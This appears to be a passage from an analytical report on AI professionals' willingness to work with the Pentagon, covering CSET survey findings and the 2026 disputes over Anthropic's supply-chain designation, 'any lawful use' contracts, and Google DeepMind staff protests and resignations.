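No published survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to ask AI staff about Pentagon projects. Research on the companies is also limited. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) identifies only one contemporary study of how much ethics affects AI firms' willingness to work with the Pentagon.

The nearest recent evidence is about students. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Its main results cover the 90 who had graduated recently or were in their final year. Forty-eight percent were not concerned about their labour being used for military purposes, and 30 percent were concerned or strongly concerned. Respondents thought only 17 percent of their field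 shared that concern, so students with doubts may feel more isolated than they are.

Many of those concerned about military use said their comfort with an employer would depend on what their own team worked on. One would still apply to a company that sold cloud services to the military, but would consider those sales when deciding whether to accept a job. These answers fit the CSET experiment, though the sample is small, about two-thirds Canadian, and mostly people who had not yet started their careers. The invitation presented the study as one about job preferences, so hostility to the military was less likely to affect who took part than in the CSET and RAND surveys.

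In a February 2026 poll of the wider public, 79 percent of 1,976 US adults also said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026).

### Willingness is not behaviour

CSET also distinguishes its survey from RAND's by arguing that RAND measured attitudes, while CSET's respondents "were assessed on behavior" because they said whether they would work on a project. CSET is right about RAND's survey, but its own survey measured stated intentions. Respondents read a paragraph about an imaginary contract and reported what they thought they would do, without accepting or declining a job.

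Intentions probably predict behaviour better than comfort does, but people often fail to act on them when money is at stake. Abdalla and colleagues compared students' ethical concerns with the companies they had applied to. Among those who had applied to a company linked to something that concerned them, only 55 percent said that learning about the link made them less likely to apply there. Some cited pay and prestige, and others thought that every large company did something objectionable. The 55 percent figure covers concerns about privacy, the environment and other issues as well as military work.

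Survey answers could also overstate willingness. An engineer who says yes to a headset project in a survey might back out after learning about the security clearance, the salary or a second use for the product.

CSET asked one question that came closer to measuring behaviour: whether concerns about working with DOD had ever affected respondents' decisions. Some of the 72 people who answered said yes, most often about where to work or which projects to take on. But these answers rely on memory, and the question misses people whose employers never offered them Pentagon work.

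## What did the findings imply for Pentagon policy, and how have they held up?

Aiken and colleagues give the Pentagon no policy advice in their report. They end it by calling their findings preliminary and asking for more surveys. The policy advice came in a companion article, *Are AI Professionals Actually Unwilling to Work for the Pentagon?*, which Defense One lists among the work of Margarita Konaev, a CSET research fellow who studies military AI and did not co-author the report.

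### The advice in the companion article

The article argues that AI professionals distrust Pentagon projects partly because they know little about them. It notes that most respondents did not know DOD's ethical principles and that 45 percent had never worked for an organisation doing DOD-funded work. CSET writes that many of the department's efforts "remain shrouded in mystery", which leads people to question its motives. The article suggests that DOD should:

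- Explain its AI priorities better.
- Correct misconceptions. Some respondents feared that they would end up building "autonomous killer drones". The article answers that US military investment in AI mostly supports systems that help people rather than replace them, which appears to be a finding of Konaev's own study from October 2020.
- Talk more about human-machine teaming, meaning software that works alongside soldiers to reduce their workload and the risks they face. CSET thought this could calm fears about misuse and also appeal to researchers who study how people and AI work together.

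The article also describes hard technical problems as the Pentagon's "ace in the hole", since the Pentagon can't match private-sector salaries. But it warns that better messaging won't solve everything, that some people may never work with the military, and that others will want more assurance about what their research would do.

The point about hard problems has the best support, because respondents chose interesting problems more often than any other benefit. The case for stressing human-machine teaming is weaker. The soldiers' headset in CSET's experiment is a fairly clear example of teaming, and fewer than half of the 19 people offered the US version were willing to work on it. Stressing teaming may still be the Pentagon's best way to attract AI professionals to combat projects.

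Telling engineers that most of the current budget goes to things other than killer drones only partly addresses their concern, because they may still worry about what the military will do with the software later. Axios noted in its coverage of the survey that the same computer vision technology can serve humanitarian or lethal purposes.

### Does familiarity produce support?

Advising the Pentagon to communicate better makes most sense if learning about its work makes people like it more. Respondents who knew more about DOD's projects were more positive about them, but Aiken told FedScoop that the link was not causal. Learning about DOD might improve people's opinion of it. People who already approve might also seek out defence work and learn about it there, or trust in the government might lead people both to follow defence projects and to support them. The familiarity comparison used 74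 people's answers to a single survey, which can't separate these explanations.

The companion article leans towards the first one, suggesting that the good impressions "could be testament to" bridge-building by the Defense Innovation Unit and the Defense Innovation Board. This is a guess, because the report has no results on either body.

People whose employers had held DOD contracts were no more positive than the rest, which is slight evidence against the idea that contact with DOD is enough to improve attitudes. But many of them probably didn't know about the contracts.

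The report describes people who know little about DOD as neutral in its findings but more negative in its conclusion, and this inconsistency also matters for its advice. People with a negative view may hold mistaken beliefs that the Pentagon could correct, but neutral people may have no settled view, and more information could push them in either direction.

CSET could have tested this fairly easily. It was already assigning contract descriptions at random, so it could have given half of the respondents a short account of real DOD projects and compared their willingness with the other half's. Its closest test was the question about the ethical principles, which had no comparison group and left most people's willingness unchanged.

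Lieutenant General Shanahan, who had speculated that the principles might have saved Google's role in Project Maven, also thought that more openness about the project's aims would have helped. It might have, but the Google employees who signed the 2018 letter objected to being in "the business of war" at all, so a clearer account of the project may not have changed their minds.

### How journalists and advocates used the survey

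FedScoop reported that AI workers "may be more inclined to contract with the military than previously thought", and attributed the perceived rift to a vocal minority. It mentioned the low response rate and noted that the survey did not measure the views of the people with the power to sign contracts, a limitation that became more important in 2026.

Axios included "with caveats" in its headline but wrote that for many in AI, the challenging work and the Pentagon's budget seemed "too good to pass up". That overstates the findings, since only 38 percent of respondents were positive. Axios also quoted Schimpf, of the defence technology company Anduril, as saying that Silicon Valley somehow believed the military shouldn't have these technologies. The survey gives little support to such a sweeping claim.

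Advocates of defence work found the combined figure for positive and neutral respondents useful. A TechCrunch article arguing against the stigma on military work cited it, in a passage that CSET reproduces on its site. Readers who saw only that figure would not learn that about half of the respondents it counted were neutral.

### Google's weapons pledge and the Anthropic dispute

Google's 2018 AI principles, published after the Maven protest, ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. The company removed both prohibitions on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement and later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, pointed out the contradiction on an internal channel, he writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's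 Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

The next dispute was between the Pentagon and a company that wanted to work with it, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

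Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered the department in January 2026 to write "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. The rest of this timeline is from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept the terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

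The Pentagon said it needed the models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations.

In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, holding that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national security risk.

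Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, including those that have shown no hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former US officials from both parties supported the request, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

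A court victory might not bring back Anthropic's business with the Pentagon. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models.

### The agreements and protests of 2026

Some Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter during the dispute, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, signed a court brief in support of Anthropic. Their employers accepted the Pentagon's terms anyway, with OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signing first. OpenAI's deal led to dissent among its staff, customer boycotts and at least one senior resignation. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said the company would renegotiate parts of it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google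 to back off on military contracts*.

Google followed in late April. On 27 April hundreds of its AI researchers asked Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, in a letter that Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes as warning that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". Google signed regardless. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks, which covered eight companies by the count in EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). (AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) counted seven.)

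Google's contract covers any lawful government purpose. It includes a statement that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI added that Google would have to remove any model safeguards that blocked something lawful the government wanted to do.

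Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. Nolan notes that the company could also point to the competitors that had signed, and to the legal and business risks of refusing. Those risks were hard to dismiss after what had happened to Anthropic.

By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures, though that figure comes from one anonymous DeepMind researcher. On 5 May DeepMind's UK staff asked the company to recognise two unions, which wanted to end the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries. Several people resigned:

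- Turner left DeepMind on 9 June. He had sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, and says the senior policy staff who were supposed to evaluate it never got back to him.
- René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, told colleagues that the classified deal had made his resignation "unavoidable", according to TechRadar's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*.
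- Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, left in early October. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was inadequate and that the company seemed unable to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI, as 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, relayed in Chinese.
- Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned later in October over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. She had joined to work on routing power through the electrical grid, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.

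Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process, which includes its AI principles, and that staff can raise concerns safely. Liguori said that people there feared retaliation. (Dean left Google too, but Turner's longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), acknowledges that no public information ties his departure to the Pentagon deal.)

### What the protests can say about opinion

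None of this measures what the average AI professional thinks, because people who sign letters or resign may differ a lot from colleagues who don't. If 1,000 of a company's 100,000 employees sign a letter, it could be that a quarter of the workforce objects and one objector in 25 signs, or that half objects and one in 50 signs.

The silence of employees who didn't sign the letter is also hard to interpret. Some didn't know about the letter, or even the deal, because Google barely discussed either internally. Others may have been afraid to sign.

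Some of the protesters were also outside the group that CSET surveyed. CSET contacted only people in six US metropolitan areas, but Liguori is an Italian living in London, and the union bid came from British staff. Of the respondents who gave their citizenship, 81 percent were American. Many of them gave the good of the country as a reason to do Pentagon work, and that reason presumably matters less to people from elsewhere. Several protesters also objected to Google's work for Israel, which the survey did not cover.

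The events neither refute nor confirm the finding that only a quarter of respondents were negative about working with the Pentagon. Very few respondents said they would resign or protest publicly over a contract, so we would expect few resignations if they meant it. But few people might also resign from a much more hostile workforce if they needed their jobs.

The events are better evidence of what AI professionals object to. In 2020, CSET's respondents raised autonomous weapons and mass surveillance unprompted, among other harms, although the survey's experiment included neither. Both uses were central to the Anthropic dispute and to the complaints about Google's deal. Anthropic's refusal also fits the conditional willingness found in the survey, though the company's leaders made that decision and it doesn't show how many of its staff agreed.

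Oversight was more prominent in 2026, probably because the contracts had changed. CSET asked about projects with a stated purpose, such as predicting storms, but an "any lawful use" agreement for a general-purpose model has no single end use for an engineer to accept or reject. An engineer who would help with disaster relief but not with targeting has to rely on someone else to prevent the model's use for targeting, so it matters a great deal whether the limits are binding.

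General-purpose models also make it harder to avoid the work quietly. That was the most common response to the headset projects in CSET's experiment. A Google engineer could refuse to join the Maven team, but anyone who improves Gemini, Google's main AI model, improves it for every customer. The anonymous DeepMind researcher complained that things they had "pushed to improve" might now harm people without enough oversight.

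### How the companion article's advice has fared

The complaints about secrecy support the part of the advice about communication. Turner learned about Google's deal late at night from a group chat, and better communication might at least have reduced suspicion that Google was hiding something.

But lack of information doesn't explain the opposition of the most active critics. Turner had read enough about military contracts to draft one, and he left because of the terms of the actual deal. His case shows that knowing more about a project can make someone less willing to work on it, which is compatible with the survey's finding that familiarity and support were correlated on average.

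The reassurance about killer drones has held up worst. In 2020 CSET could point to what the Pentagon was funding, but by 2026 the Pentagon was insisting on contracts without binding limits on autonomous weapons. That doesn't prove it plans to build weapons that choose their own targets, and it says the law should set the limits. But engineers who want a firm assurance are unlikely to settle for better messaging after the department rejected a company's request to put that assurance in a contract.

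### Employees have less leverage than in 2018

The protests of 2018 helped to end Google's work on Maven, but those of 2026 have not reversed its classified deal.

Laura Nolan (not the Fortune reporter), who resigned from Google over Maven, attributed the change partly to layoffs, which have weakened employees' position, and to companies' belief that AI may be able to replace some engineers. She also said that after Maven, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, making it harder for employees to organise. The anonymous DeepMind researcher agreed that shrinking headcounts have made internal pressure less effective. Both are critics of the deal, and nobody appears to have measured employees' leverage systematically, but the different outcomes in 2018 and 2026 fit their account.

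Employees still have leverage. OpenAI promised to renegotiate after its staff objected, although customers were also boycotting it. Turner believes that Dean could have stopped Google's deal by threatening to leave. That is speculation, but losing a few people it can't replace would probably hurt a company more than a petition with many signatures.

CSET surveyed AI professionals partly because it was concerned that the Pentagon depends on engineers who might refuse to help. That concern is weaker if the Pentagon can license a finished model, because it then mainly needs an executive's approval, and the survey did not examine executives' views separately. Engineers' willingness still matters for specifically military work, such as tuning frontier models for military use. Vincent reported in September that the Pentagon had begun to deploy models tuned this way.

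Even in 2020, AI professionals were divided over how much influence they had. Forty-six percent of those CSET asked said their input mattered to their organisation's decisions about funding sources, while 35 percent disagreed. Nearly all of the 62 people who answered a separate question thought national governments should be responsible for limiting the harm from new AI technology, and 91 percent said the same of companies. They ranked individual researchers as the least responsible. Turner came to a similar view after his campaign failed. He now argues that society can't rely on principled employees to stand firm and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation.
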